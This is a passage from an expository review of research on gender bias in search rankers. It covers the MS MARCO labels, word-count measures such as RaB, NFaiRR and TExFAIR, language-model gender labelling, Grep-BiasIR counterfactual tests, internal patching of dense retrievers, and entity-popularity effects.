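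Findings on whether women need stronger publication records than men to get a biography vary by period and field. Earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics found that male academics were roughly twice as likely as female academics to have a biography, and that women often needed more publications to get one. In a more recent sample of biologists, the men with biographies have more publications and citations than the women. Earlier studies also found shorter articles for female academics, but the women in the biology sample have longer articles than men with the same h-index, a measure of publications and citations. A longer article doesn't always have an advantage in search, because BM25 gives each occurrence of a word less weight in a long document.

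All this happened while most editors were men, so the gender makeup of the editors evidently doesn't determine the outcome. A 2008 survey put men at more than 80% of editors, and according to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), later studies with better samples changed the estimate but not the basic conclusion.

Older comparisons suggest that editors added to the historical gap. A 2011 study by Reagle and Rhue, summarised in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015), found that Wikipedia had more biographies of women than *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but that its omissions were less balanced between women and men, especially among lesser-known people. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016) concluded that Wikipedia's articles portray women and men differently in ways that mirroring the offline world could not fully explain. It left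 open how much the same bias affected who got an article.

Nobody has measured what the balance would be without any of these influences. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), who ran a shared evaluation on Wikipedia articles, say there are no good data on what the balance should be for any given topic.

### Gender in the MS MARCO labels

Counts of training labels instead measure whether the passage that answers a query about one gender is about the same gender. Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues (2025), in *Gender disentangled representation learning in neural rankers*, drew a random sample of 10,000 MS MARCO queries, split evenly between male-affiliated and female-affiliated. A question about King Philip of Spain or the age for prostate cancer is male-affiliated, and one about early signs of pregnancy is female-affiliated.

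Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that about 16% of the male queries "returned" documents predominantly affiliated with women, and over 22% of the female queries returned predominantly male ones. These documents are presumably labelled passages rather than search results, because they present the figures as bias in the training data and later call them disparities in relevance judgements. Both percentages depend on the threshold for counting a passage as predominantly male or female.

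With about 5,000 queries on each side, a gap of six points is far too large to be chance. But a modest surplus of male text in the collection could produce both percentages even if the editors who marked the passages had no preference for men. Suppose that the passage's gender was unrelated to the query's in 38% of queries, and that 58% of those passages were male because the web has more text about men. Female queries would then lead to male passages 22% of the time (0.38 × 0.58), and male queries to female passages 16% of the time (0.38 × 0.42).

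Seyedsalehi and colleagues also found that male queries have higher BM25 scores with their relevant passages than female queries do. Male queries share more of their wording with those passages, so a word-matching system can find the passages more easily.

Bigdeli and colleagues (2021) studied how the labelled passages portray women and men. According to Seyedsalehi and colleagues, Bigdeli's team used a BERT model to classify a large set of MS MARCO queries by gender, then ran the associated documents through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in psychological categories. Stereotypical differences were common, particularly in words about emotion, thinking, personal concerns and motivation. These differences are only indirect evidence of which people a ranker would put first.

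Skew can enter the labels through biased judges as well as biased text. Krieg et al., whose gender-neutral queries were described earlier, showed participants queries together with relevant and non-relevant documents that contained different gender indications, and asked them to rate relevance. The average ratings differed between documents with different gender content, so relevance judgments can depend partly on whom a text is about. The experiment was small and used queries chosen to be sensitive to bias. MS MARCO's editors also worked differently, marking the passages they had used to write an answer, which may make the effect weaker or stronger.

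Neither count covers queries like "famous doctor". The 10,000 queries all have a gender affiliation, and this one has none.

### From counts to rankings

The 16% and 22% that Seyedsalehi and colleagues report can't establish on their own that a trained ranker will prefer male documents, as the paper suggests, because training compares marked passages with unmarked ones and these figures describe only one side of that comparison. If 60% of both kinds were about men, gender would not help to tell them apart, and training would not push the model to use it. If 60% of the marked passages and 50% of the others were about men, a model that learned the pattern perfectly under the loss function described earlier would treat a passage about a man as 1.5 times as likely to be the answer as an otherwise identical one about a woman (0.6/0.5 divided by 0.4/0.5). A model can also pick up associations from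 its earlier language training, which counting MS MARCO labels would not detect.

Counts of a collection have a similar limit. A ranker draws its top ten from the documents that match the query, and the share of women among them may be far from the 20% for English Wikipedia as a whole. If women were 10% of the biographies of famous doctors, a ranker that ignored gender entirely would return a page with no women about 35% of the time. At 20%, as in the earlier example, it would do so about 10% of the time. Someone who knew only the figure for the whole encyclopedia would be too quick to blame the ranker for such a page. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and attribute the results to a heavily male collection when the ranker is also pushing women down.

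## Tests that count gendered words in search results

To find out what a ranker adds to the skew already in a collection, researchers run the same queries through several rankers and compare the results. Tens of thousands of result pages are too many to read by hand, so Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) used a program to count gendered words. Much of the later work on MS MARCO uses their method or a variation of it.

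### Scoring a passage and a page

The method uses two lists of 32 words, one female (*she*, *her*, *woman*) and one male (*he*, *his*, *man*). Each passage gets a female score and a male score. In the yes/no version, a score is 1 if the passage contains any word from the list and 0 otherwise. In the frequency version, the score adds up the logarithm of each listed word's count, so the tenth "he" adds less than the second.

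Rank bias, or RaB, is the average difference between the two scores over the first *t* results:

$$\text{RaB}_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(m(d_i)-f(d_i)\big)$$

Here *m(dᵢ)* and *f(dᵢ)* are the male and female scores of the passage in place *i*. A positive value means that the page leans male. RaB ignores the order of the results, so Rekabsaz and Schedl also used average rank bias, or ARaB. It takes RaB for the first result alone, then for the first two, and so on, and averages them:

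$$\text{ARaB}_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\text{RaB}_x$$

A passage near the top counts toward more of these averages, so it has more influence. A ranker's score on each measure is its average over all queries.

Suppose a search for "famous doctor" returns these four passages:

| Place | Passage | Male words | Female words | *m* − *f* (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biography of a man | 4 | 0 | 1 |
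| 2 | History of a hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Biography of a woman, with one "he" for a colleague | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Biography of a woman | 0 | 2 | −1 |

RaB is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0, which suggests a balanced page. ARaB is (1 + 0.5 + 0.33 + 0) / 4 = 0.46, because the man comes first. In the third row, a single "he" cancelled out a whole biography of a woman, which is a weakness of the yes/no version.

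In the printed formula for the frequency version, a word that occurs once adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A program also needs a rule for words that don't occur, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common fix is to add 1 to every count before taking the logarithm. If each count in the table comes from one repeated word, RaB is −0.10 by the printed formula (skipping absent words) and −0.05 with the fix. Anyone who wants to reproduce a published figure therefore has to check the code as well as the formula.

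### The 2020 result

Rekabsaz and Schedl compared BM25 with six neural rankers on 1,765 non-gendered queries. They started with 55,578 MS MARCO queries, picked those for which the models' own results were most gendered, and had crowdworkers check that the queries themselves did not refer to gender.

All the rankers leaned male, including BM25, and the neural ones leaned further. From BM25 to BERT-Base, RaB over the first five results rose 43%, from 0.074 to 0.106, while MRR rose from 0.192 to 0.342. Rekabsaz and Schedl made 96 comparisons between a neural model and BM25, using different versions of the measure and different page lengths, and BM25 leaned further male in only four. The lean was also generally stronger when a model started from word vectors pre-trained on other text, which is some evidence that part of it came from that earlier training and not from the MS MARCO labels.

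This is the main evidence for the claim that neural rankers intensify gender bias, but the choice of queries is a weakness. The 1,765 queries are the roughly 3% of the original set with the most gendered results, so they can't be used to estimate how large the lean is for a typical query. The choice could also have affected the comparison between rankers. Six of the seven were neural, so if each ranker had equal weight in the selection, it would have favoured queries on which neural rankers in particular return gendered text.

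### A baseline without a ranker

RaB also cannot separate bias added by the ranker from bias already in the collection. If women were 20% of the relevant biographies, and each biography used only words of its subject's gender, a ranker that ignored gender would have a yes/no RaB of about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) addressed this with a new measure and a baseline that doesn't depend on any ranker.

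The new measure starts with how neutral each passage is. A passage with at most one gendered word has a neutrality of 1. For any other passage, with *m* and *f* now standing for plain counts of male and female words, neutrality is

$$\omega(d)=1-\frac{|m-f|}{m+f}$$

A passage with only male words or only female words gets 0, and one with equal numbers of both gets 1. The score for a page adds up the neutrality of its passages with the position weights used in nDCG, and divides by the highest total that any reordering of the candidate passages could reach:

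$$\text{NFaiRR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\omega(d_i)/\log_2(1+i)}{\text{the same sum for the most neutral order}}$$

NFaiRR stands for normalised fairness of retrieval results. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more neutral pages. The four passages in the table have neutralities of 0, 1, 0.5 and 0, for a weighted total of 0.88. If the candidates included at least four fully neutral passages, the best possible total would be 2.56, and the page's NFaiRR would be 0.88 / 2.56 = 0.34.

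The baseline is the average score a page would get if the candidates were shuffled at random. It can be calculated without shuffling, because every passage is equally likely to land in every place. If there are enough neutral candidates to fill the page, the baseline is the average neutrality of all the candidates. The gap between 1 and the baseline is then collection skew, and the gap between the baseline and a ranker's score is ranker skew.

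Rekabsaz and colleagues also chose their queries differently. Two postdoctoral researchers who work on bias read through non-gendered queries and kept those where both thought gendered results would be socially problematic, for instance because they could reinforce stereotypes about careers, health or politics. Examples are "how important is a governor?" and "when do babies start eating whole foods". They selected 215 of the 1,765 queries and another 30 from TREC 2019. Rekabsaz and colleagues expanded the word lists to 158 words per gender, mainly by adding first names.

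| | MS MARCO (215 queries) | TREC 2019 (30 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: whole collection | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Baseline: BM25's top 200 | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| BM25 | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| Four older neural rerankers | 0.813 to 0.842 | 0.970 to 0.988 |
| Two small BERT rerankers | 0.852 and 0.854 | 0.967 and 0.974 |

On the MS MARCO queries, every ranker was less neutral than a random shuffle of its own candidates. By this measure, most of the skew on the page comes from the ranking. Collection skew accounts for 0.052 of BM25's shortfall from 1 (1 minus 0.948), and the ranking accounts for 0.162. For the better of the two BERT rerankers, the ranking accounts for 0.094.

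That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, BM25 picked the 200 candidates that were shuffled, so the "collection" figure already reflects a first round of ranking. A random draw from them also includes passages that don't answer the query, and these may well be more neutral than good answers. For "famous doctor", the candidates might include pages on medical degrees and hospital opening hours. A ranker that correctly moved the biographies above those pages would score far below the baseline. On the 215 queries, however, relevance does not seem to explain the gap. When Rekabsaz and colleagues moved the labelled passages to the top of each list, BM25's score rose slightly, from 0.786 to 0.809, and the BERT rerankers' scores rose by 0.006.

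The 215 queries were also drawn from the 1,765 that already had unusually gendered results, so part of their gap from a random shuffle comes from how they were chosen. The TREC 2019 queries did not go through that filter, and on them the gap nearly disappears, with all the rankers scoring between 0.967 and 0.988. Scores this close to the maximum also make it very hard to tell the rankers apart. There are only 30 TREC queries, but they suggest that the large gap on MS MARCO applies to queries prone to gendered results and not to search in general.

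### Opposite answers on the same queries

The table also contradicts the 2020 study's main finding, that neural rankers, especially the BERT models, leaned further male than BM25. In 2021 BM25 and a variant of it were the least neutral rankers on the MS MARCO queries, and the BERT rerankers were the most neutral, apart from a version trained to remove gender information. Rekabsaz and colleagues attribute the difference between rankers to noisier results from the word-matching methods.

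The reversal also appears on the full set of non-gendered queries from 2020, so the smaller query set does not explain it. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) tested BM25 against ten newer rankers on the full set, and all ten had significantly higher NFaiRR. BM25 scored 0.723, a BERT reranker 0.779 and ANCE, a dense retriever, 0.799.

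They also criticise NFaiRR itself, using an example similar to "famous doctor". They compare two pages of results for "who is the best football player" in which each passage is about only one gender. One page mixes passages about women and men, and the other is far less balanced. Both have an NFaiRR of zero, because the measure is calculated from each passage separately and every passage is one-sided.

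Their alternative, TExFAIR, adds up gendered words over the whole page, giving more weight to words in high positions and in short passages. It compares the male and female shares of that total with an equal split, then shrinks the gap in proportion to how much of the page's exposure goes to passages with no gendered words. A value of 1 means no gap. The four-passage example has a TExFAIR of about 0.77 if the passages are equally long.

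For a search that should return people, the choice of measure matters a great deal. Here are three possible pages of ten results for "famous doctor", assuming that the biographies are equally long and each uses the same number of gendered words, all of its subject's gender:

| Ten results | RaB (yes/no) | NFaiRR | TExFAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten biographies of men | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Men and women alternating, a man first | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
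| Ten passages with no gendered words | 0 | 1 | 1 |

NFaiRR cannot distinguish a page of only men from an evenly mixed one. It would give the best score to a page with no biographies, even though that page would answer the query poorly. RaB and TExFAIR both suit the query better.

Even by TExFAIR, however, nine of the ten neural rankers scored significantly better than BM25 on the full set of 2020 queries, although the differences were small (0.748 for BM25 and 0.758 for the BERT reranker). The shift from signed word scores to neutrality therefore cannot fully explain the reversal.

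Averaging may be another reason. Opposite leans cancel out in RaB's average but add up in NFaiRR and TExFAIR, which ignore direction. Suppose BM25's pages lean male by 0.5 for "surgeon" and female by 0.4 for "nurse", while a neural ranker's pages lean male by 0.3 for "surgeon" and are balanced for "nurse". The signed averages are 0.05 for BM25 and 0.15 for the neural ranker, so the neural ranker looks three times worse. The average sizes of the lean are 0.45 and 0.15, so it looks three times better. Both descriptions would be correct, because the neural ranker is closer to balance on each query but its remaining lean is all male.

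Neither study checks whether this happened, and the models and word lists also differed. On queries prone to gendered results, neural rankers had a larger net lean towards men in 2020, but in later tests they returned pages that were more neutral and somewhat more balanced. This evidence is too limited to support the general claim that neural rankers intensify gender bias. For "famous doctor", the net lean is the more worrying finding, because it would add up for a user who searches for a series of professions.

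Abolghasemi and colleagues also measure a ranker's sensitivity to gender separately from the gender balance of its result pages. When they swapped the gender of every gendered word in the collection, BM25's rankings changed about as little as the neural rerankers' did, even though BM25's result pages were the least balanced.

### What the word counts pick up

Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, tested how closely the measures agree on a single ranker. They took BM25's top ten results for each of the 1,765 queries, sorted the queries from most to least biased by each measure, and cut each list into quarters. Measures that agreed would put the same queries in the same quarter. NFaiRR and the two versions of ARaB agreed fairly well on the most and least biased queries, but in the middle two quarters they shared only about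 half their queries. Random sorting would give an overlap of a quarter, so the measures are related, but not closely enough for a paper to report only one, since a method that reduces bias by one measure may not do so by another.

The results also depend on the word list. Klasnja and colleagues recomputed the measures with a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words. With fewer words, the scores bunched together, and the measures became worse at telling a skewed page from a balanced one. Ratz, Schedl and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison*, likewise found that measures based on gendered words are highly sensitive to a text's wording.

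In another test, Klasnja and colleagues found that all three measures correlate most strongly with the number of references to men. The number of references to women has the second-strongest correlation with ARaB but is not among the top five for NFaiRR. The researchers conclude that NFaiRR may be biased. Another possible explanation is that MS MARCO passages contain more male words than female ones, in which case the amount of male wording would largely determine how gendered a passage looks.

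For a search about people, these errors matter in specific ways:

- **Names without pronouns.** "Joseph Lister introduced antiseptic surgery in Glasgow" contains none of the basic gendered words, so the 2020 method would treat it as neutral. The first names added in 2021 help only partly. They come from US birth records, and a name qualifies if at least 75% of the babies given it were of one gender. A list of US names is much more likely to include Joseph than Anandibai, so the method would miss the gender of Indian doctors more often than that of American ones.
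- **Gendered words about nobody in particular.** A passage on ear infections that says "ask your doctor whether he recommends antibiotics" counts towards the male score. Rekabsaz and colleagues count such cases on purpose. In their example, a passage that calls a state governor "he" throughout portrays the job as male. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is not the same as ranking men above women.
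- **Other people in the text.** A biography of Elizabeth Blackwell may mention her father, her brothers and the men who refused to admit her to medical school. These words count against her.

Longer biographies usually repeat the subject's pronoun many times, so these errors should be smaller for them than for the short passages in MS MARCO.

All the experiments here use two genders, although the formulas could accommodate more. None of them measures where people come from. The 2021 framework would work for any group that has a word list, but place names make a poor one because they would capture where people travelled as well as where they were from. A biography of an American surgeon who worked in Nairobi mentions Kenya, and one of a Kenyan surgeon who trained in Edinburgh mentions Scotland.

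Ratz and colleagues compare lists of search results with one another instead of using word lists. They run a neutral query alongside a male and a female version, and measure which of the two gendered lists the neutral results resemble more. For "famous doctor", these versions might be "famous male doctor" and "famous female doctor". The notes for their code, *search result bias metrics*, describe 280 queries on eight topics, each in three versions. The method doesn't require judging the content of a passage, and it could also work for place ("famous Nigerian doctor"). However, it assumes that the gendered queries return comparable lists, which may not be true for biographies. Writers often call someone the first female doctor in a country but rarely describe a man as a male doctor, so the male query may retrieve a different kind of page.

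### Whether results echo the query's stereotype

The measures so far test whether a page is balanced. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (Fabris, Purpura and colleagues, 2020) instead measures whether a search engine answers stereotypically female queries with female language and stereotypically male queries with male language. The sentence "The nurse is affectionate" contains no gendered words from the usual lists, but it links a stereotypically female job with a stereotypically female trait.

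To detect this, they use word vectors trained on news text. They take ten pairs such as *she* and *he* or *mother* and *father*, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the direction that the differences have in common. A word's position along this direction is its genderedness. *Sister* scores 0.31 and *brother* scores −0.22, but words with no gender in their definition also get a score. The measure then takes four steps:

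1. A query's genderedness is the average over its words.
2. A document's genderedness is the average over its words, leaving out those that also occur in the query.
3. The genderedness of a ranking is the average over its documents, with more weight on the top positions.
4. Plotting rankings against queries and fitting a straight line gives the result. The slope of the line is the gender stereotype reinforcement, or GSR.

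In an artificial collection of sentences such as "The woman is a plumber", a search engine that returned only the stereotypical sentence for each job had a slope of 1.61. The slope was zero for an engine that returned both sentences and −1.61 for one that returned only the opposite sentence.

Real documents on some topics need gendered vocabulary. An article that answers a query on in vitro fertilisation will use words about pregnancy. Fabris and colleagues therefore compared each ranker with a perfect search engine that returns exactly the documents assessors had marked as relevant. On a standard collection of 528,000 news documents with 249 queries, the perfect engine had a positive slope and a random one had a slope close to zero.

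BM25 and two other word-matching methods came close to the perfect engine. Three methods that rank documents by averaging their word vectors had steeper slopes, so they strengthened the stereotypes in the queries. Two neural rankers that used the same vectors as input did so less, which Fabris and colleagues attribute to training that reduced the weight of the gender direction. This suggests that a ranker trained on relevance labels need not pass on all the bias in its word vectors. The neural rankers date from around 2016, before BERT.

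The method counted the query "child labor" as female, because "labor" also means giving birth and a word has only one vector. GSR is a slope, so it can't detect a lean that is the same for every query. If an engine returned mostly men for "famous doctor", "famous nurse" and every other profession, the whole line would shift towards male but its slope would stay the same. GSR would miss the kind of net lean that Rekabsaz and Schedl reported.

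### Language models as judges

*Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes labeling the gender of passages with language models instead of word lists. A language model can identify a passage about Joseph Lister as being about a man even if it contains no pronouns. The paper also gives the example of a clinic report on a nine-year-old boy whose mother brought him in. The 2021 method labels the report neutral because its male and female words balance out, while the language model labels it male.

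To check the labels against people's judgements, they collected 893 passages that BM25 and three neural rerankers had returned for 40 of the MS MARCO queries described above. Three crowdworkers labelled each passage as male, female or neutral. The instructions told them to ignore stereotypes, so a passage about jewellery or nursing was neutral unless it referred to a specific gender. By majority vote, 636 passages were neutral, 144 male and 113 female. The workers' agreement was moderate, at 0.575 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even people following the same instructions often disagree about which gender a passage favours.

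Mousavian and colleagues tested GPT-4o and four open models with several prompts, and compared the models' labels with the human ones using a similar statistic, Cohen's kappa. They ran the same comparison on Grep-BiasIR, the collection of short texts written in male, female and neutral versions.

| Labels compared with human ones | Grep-BiasIR | MS MARCO passages |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (NFaiRR neutrality) | 0.270 | 0.387 |
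| Best language model and prompt | 0.858 | 0.572 |
| Settings that beat the word counts | 15 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

The best setting for Grep-BiasIR was GPT-4o with a prompt that asked it to explain its reasoning. The best for MS MARCO was Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with one example in the prompt. On Grep-BiasIR, almost every setting was a large improvement over counting words. On the real web passages in MS MARCO, the results depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 across four prompts, and most combinations of model and prompt did worse than counting words. Without human labels to test prompts on, a researcher could easily have picked one of these worse combinations.

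The comparison is also slightly uneven because the word counts can only separate neutral from non-neutral passages, while the models chose among three labels. The tested models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to the prompt. But newer models can't agree with the human labels much more closely than the annotators agreed with each other, unless the majority vote removed most of the noise.

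With a gender label for each passage, the three groups' shares of exposure are easy to compute. Mousavian and colleagues combine them into a measure called class-wise weighted exposure:

$$\text{CWEx}=\alpha\,E_{\text{neutral}}-(1-\alpha)\,\big|E_{\text{male}}-E_{\text{female}}\big|$$

Each *E* is a group's share of exposure, and α sets how much the measure favours neutral passages over an even split. With α at 0.5, the page of ten men from the earlier table has a CWEx of −0.5 and the alternating page has −0.05, so CWEx distinguishes the two pages, whereas NFaiRR does not. A page with no gendered passages gets the highest value, 0.5. For a search about people, α should be close to zero, so that the score depends almost entirely on the gap in exposure between men and women.

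Mousavian and colleagues use the human labels to report separately the gap in exposure between male and female passages. The gap was smaller for a large BERT reranker than for BM25 on all three sets of queries, with gaps of 0.050 against 0.091 on Grep-BiasIR, 0.009 against 0.035 on the 2020 queries and 0.040 against 0.054 on the 2021 queries. The 2020 and 2021 figures, both from MS MARCO, come from only 20 queries each, and another reranker, TinyBERT, had a wider gap than BM25 on the 2021 queries. These results agree more with the later studies than with the 2020 one, but they are too few to settle the question.

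Giving a whole passage one gender label can also hide the women in it. One example in the crowdworkers' instructions is a sentence that lists six successful computer scientists, five men and Grace Hopper, and the correct label is "male". The list therefore counts the same as one with no women. A search for "famous doctor" often returns lists like this. Mousavian and colleagues say that their approach could extend to race, age and ethnicity, but their 893 passages are labelled only for gender, so they can't be used to check a model's guess about where a doctor came from.

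## Tests that change only the person or the gender in a text

Word counts can show that one ranker's results lean further towards men than another's, but not that gender caused the difference, because passages about men and women also differ in topic, length and vocabulary. To remove those other differences, a researcher can take one passage, change only its gendered words, and compare the scores that a ranker gives the two versions for the same query. A neural ranker normally gives the same text the same score every time, so any gap must come from the changed words.

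A pronoun-swap test measures only the effect of writing "she" instead of "he" in one text. *Bias in Bios* showed that real biographies of women and men differ in more than pronouns, so a ranker that passed every pronoun test could still rank women lower.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) applies the same design to pairs of documents that differ in length, repetition, literal wording or the position of the answer. It reports that retrievers can rank passages that are short, have early mentions or match the query literally above passages that contain the factual evidence. If biographies of women tended to be longer, or to name the profession later, a ranker with these biases would rank them differently even if it did not respond to gender.

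### The Grep-BiasIR texts

*Grep-BiasIR* is the main set of matched texts for search. It has 118 queries, none of which mentions a gender, on seven topics that include careers, child care and appearance. Each query comes with one relevant and one non-relevant document, each made up of a title and a short text. Every document has a male, a female and a neutral version, which makes 708 texts. The versions differ only in words such as *men*, *father* and *he*, which become *women*, *mother* and *she* in the female version and *people*, *parent* and *you* in the neutral one.

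For the query "how to become ceo", the relevant text describes a study of people who want the job, and its three versions call them men, women or people. The non-relevant text is about work-life balance in the construction industry. It lets researchers check that a ranker scores a good answer above a bad one before they compare the ranker's scores for the three versions.

A few queries ask for people, and the one closest to "famous doctor" is "most important scientists in the world". One of its documents lists Sara Josephine Baker, Ben Barres and Lauren Esposito, and the neutral version gives only their surnames.

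The creators took the relevant documents from Google results and wrote some of the non-relevant ones themselves. They acknowledge that the collection is small, covers only two genders and reflects a Western view of stereotypes. Mousavian and colleagues call it the only annotated dataset available in search research, which is why much of the evidence below comes from the same 118 queries and their short, edited texts.

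### Which version scores highest

BM25 often scores the male and female versions equally. In the CEO example, the query contains none of the swapped words and both versions have the same number of words, so their scores are identical. The neutral version scores very slightly higher because it is one word shorter ("the male CEOs" becomes "the CEOs"). This difference in length makes comparisons with the neutral version less clean than comparisons between the male and female ones.

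Sundararaman and Subramanian (2022), in *Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models*, tested BERT by keeping the model fixed and training one final layer to tell relevant from non-relevant documents. They trained this layer on one topic at a time and tested it on the other six. It was right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the documents it classified correctly, the neutral version scored highest 56% of the time, the male version 26% and the female version 19%, averaged over the seven training topics.

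The male version beat the female one after training on six of the seven topics, by 31% to 13% for careers. The exception was child care, where the female version won by 30% to 16%. All three versions of a document have the same relevance label, so the labels did not favour either gender. The skew probably came from associations already in BERT, which different training topics brought out to different degrees. Each topic has only 12 to 23 queries, so a few documents could change any of these percentages.

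Chen and colleagues found the same order in five dense retrievers. Many documents scored about the same in all three versions, but where the scores differed, the neutral version usually scored highest, followed by the male and then the female. When a document's male version scored well below the neutral one, its female version tended to as well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 across documents. This suggests that mentioning any gender had a larger effect than which gender it was. Since biographies nearly always indicate a gender, the smaller gap between male and female is the one that matters for a search like "famous doctor".

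Language models used as judges don't show a consistent lean. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added male-coded or female-coded names to résumés and compared the models' ratings with their ratings of the same résumés without names. A Gemini model rated one underqualified résumé lower with either kind of name. A Claude model rated a well-qualified human-resources résumé higher with either kind, while a DeepSeek model rated it higher only with female-coded names. Screening résumés is a different task from ranking search results, but these findings are a reason not to assume that language-model rerankers share the lean of older retrievers.

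### Tracing the signal inside a retriever

Chen and colleagues also asked which parts of a retriever produce the gap. A dense retriever first turns each word into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through several layers, six or twelve in the models they studied. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information from some words to others. At the end, the model reduces the vectors to one, either by taking the vector for a special marker at the start of the text or by averaging them all.

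Their first method, activation patching, swaps internal values between two versions of a document:

1. Run both versions through the model and save the internal vectors.
2. Run the lower-scoring version again, but replace one of its vectors with the matching vector from the higher-scoring version.
3. Measure how far the score moves towards the higher one, and repeat for other words and layers.

The measure is

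$$\text{effect}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1+(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

If the two versions score 10 and 12 and the patched run scores 11, the effect is 1/√5, or 0.45. A patch that closed the whole gap would have an effect of 0.89. The denominator stops pairs with almost equal scores from distorting the average.

The gendered words already had an effect in the embeddings, largely because of the test's design. When two texts differ in one word, replacing that word's embedding turns one text into the other, so the whole gap has to appear there. The later layers are more informative. In models that use the marker's vector, the gendered word became less important in these layers and the marker more important, so attention was probably moving the signal from the word to the marker. In models that average the vectors, the signal stayed with the gendered word.

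The second method, path patching, traces the signal along one route at a time. The researchers replace the output of one head, record what a later component then computes, and insert only that result into a new run. In the six-layer DistilBERT models, which have 72 heads, the same five heads in the last two layers contributed most to the gap in all three comparisons (male against female, male against neutral and female against neutral). A larger BERT model also relied on a few late heads, while in MiniLM the effect was spread across more heads.

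As a check, Chen and colleagues replaced each of these heads' outputs with its average over the dataset. The score gaps shrank, most of all between male and female versions, but the largest gaps in the two comparisons with neutral versions did not. Most of those came from documents whose neutral word also appeared in the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". The neutral version scored higher because it matched the query.

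Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads carry both gender and word matching. Attention patterns support this, since the heads gave more weight to words shared with the query in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones. This evidence is indirect because a dense retriever encodes a document without seeing the query, so the heads can only emphasise words that are likely to matter. If the heads carried all of the word matching, disabling them should also have shrunk the "partner" gaps.

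The overlap rules out the simplest repair, which is to switch off the heads that carry gender. If those heads also help match documents to queries, switching them off could make the search worse.

Chen and colleagues also tried steering, a gentler intervention. They averaged the difference between the internal vectors of male and female versions, then added a multiple of that average as the model ran, at strengths from −5 to 5, on 100 documents. Steering the embeddings in either direction shrank the gap between male and female versions, which might be real neutralisation or just noise drowning out the signal. Steering the late heads gave more control, with a strength of 5 favouring the female versions and −5 the male ones. The paper reports score gaps and how often each version won, but not whether the steered models still found relevant documents. All five models are small by current standards,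 and the study didn't test rerankers.

### Erasing gender from the vectors

A ranker also needs gender information for queries such as "who was the first female prime minister of Finland?". In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a retriever is left without this information. They trained 25 copies of Contriever from 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. On biographies from the web and Wikipedia, a simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the retrievers' vectors more easily than their occupation.

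They then removed the directions in the vectors that such a classifier uses, until almost no gender information could be recovered. On questions people had asked Google, nDCG fell by about five points for those that specified a gender and stayed the same for questions about people that did not. It fell equally for questions about men and questions about women, so the gap between them did not change. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the gap came from the documents or the questions. For example, articles about women might be less informative, or questions about women might be harder.

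This is compatible with the results on *Grep-BiasIR*, because Chen and colleagues measured how wording changes scores when gender should be irrelevant, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured how well a retriever answers questions that specify a gender. Gendered words can affect scores without explaining the whole gap in real search results. The removal method also eliminates only information that a linear classifier can detect.

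The 25 copies reached the same training accuracy, yet one copy was the best on one benchmark dataset and the worst on another. A gap found in a single trained model may therefore be partly due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the broad pattern that Chen and colleagues found, because all five retrievers they studied share it.

### Well-known people and expected answers

A search for "famous doctor" has to choose between different people, so how a ranker scores each person may matter more than how it handles pronouns. In 2021 tests by Sciavolino and colleagues, dense retrievers did well on common names and poorly on rare ones. One possible reason from the same study is that, before further training, passages answering birthplace questions were close together in the retriever's vector space, which made it hard to tell one person's passage from another's. After training on up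 to 8,000 birthplace questions about other people, the retriever's success rate on such questions rose to 74%, about level with BM25's. Across all 24 types of question, it reached only 56%, still well behind BM25.

Retrievers' preference for famous people is easier to see when people share a name. In a sample of Wikipedia, 93% of mentions of "George Washington" refer to the president, so a retriever can do well by always returning him, even when the question is about the baseball player. In tests built around shared names, Leszczynski, Fu and colleagues (2022) report in *TABi* that Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever ranked the right entity first 34.8% of the time for popular entities and 16.3% for rare ones. The gap was much smaller for a word-matching method, at 22.9% and 20.8%.

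Newer retrievers also miss some entities consistently, as Taghavi and colleagues showed in tests of Contriever. These entities, which they call blind spots, tended to occupy their own regions of the vector space. Across eight retrievers, predictions made from an entity's vector alone correlated at 0.64 to 0.78 with how often the retriever found it. Adding short encyclopedia descriptions to documents that mentioned likely blind spots raised nDCG@10 by about 4.5 points on average, more than describing randomly chosen entities did. They regard blind spots as a fairness problem because these entities get less exposure than their relevance warrants. Their results sort entities by how easy they are to find, not by gender or country.

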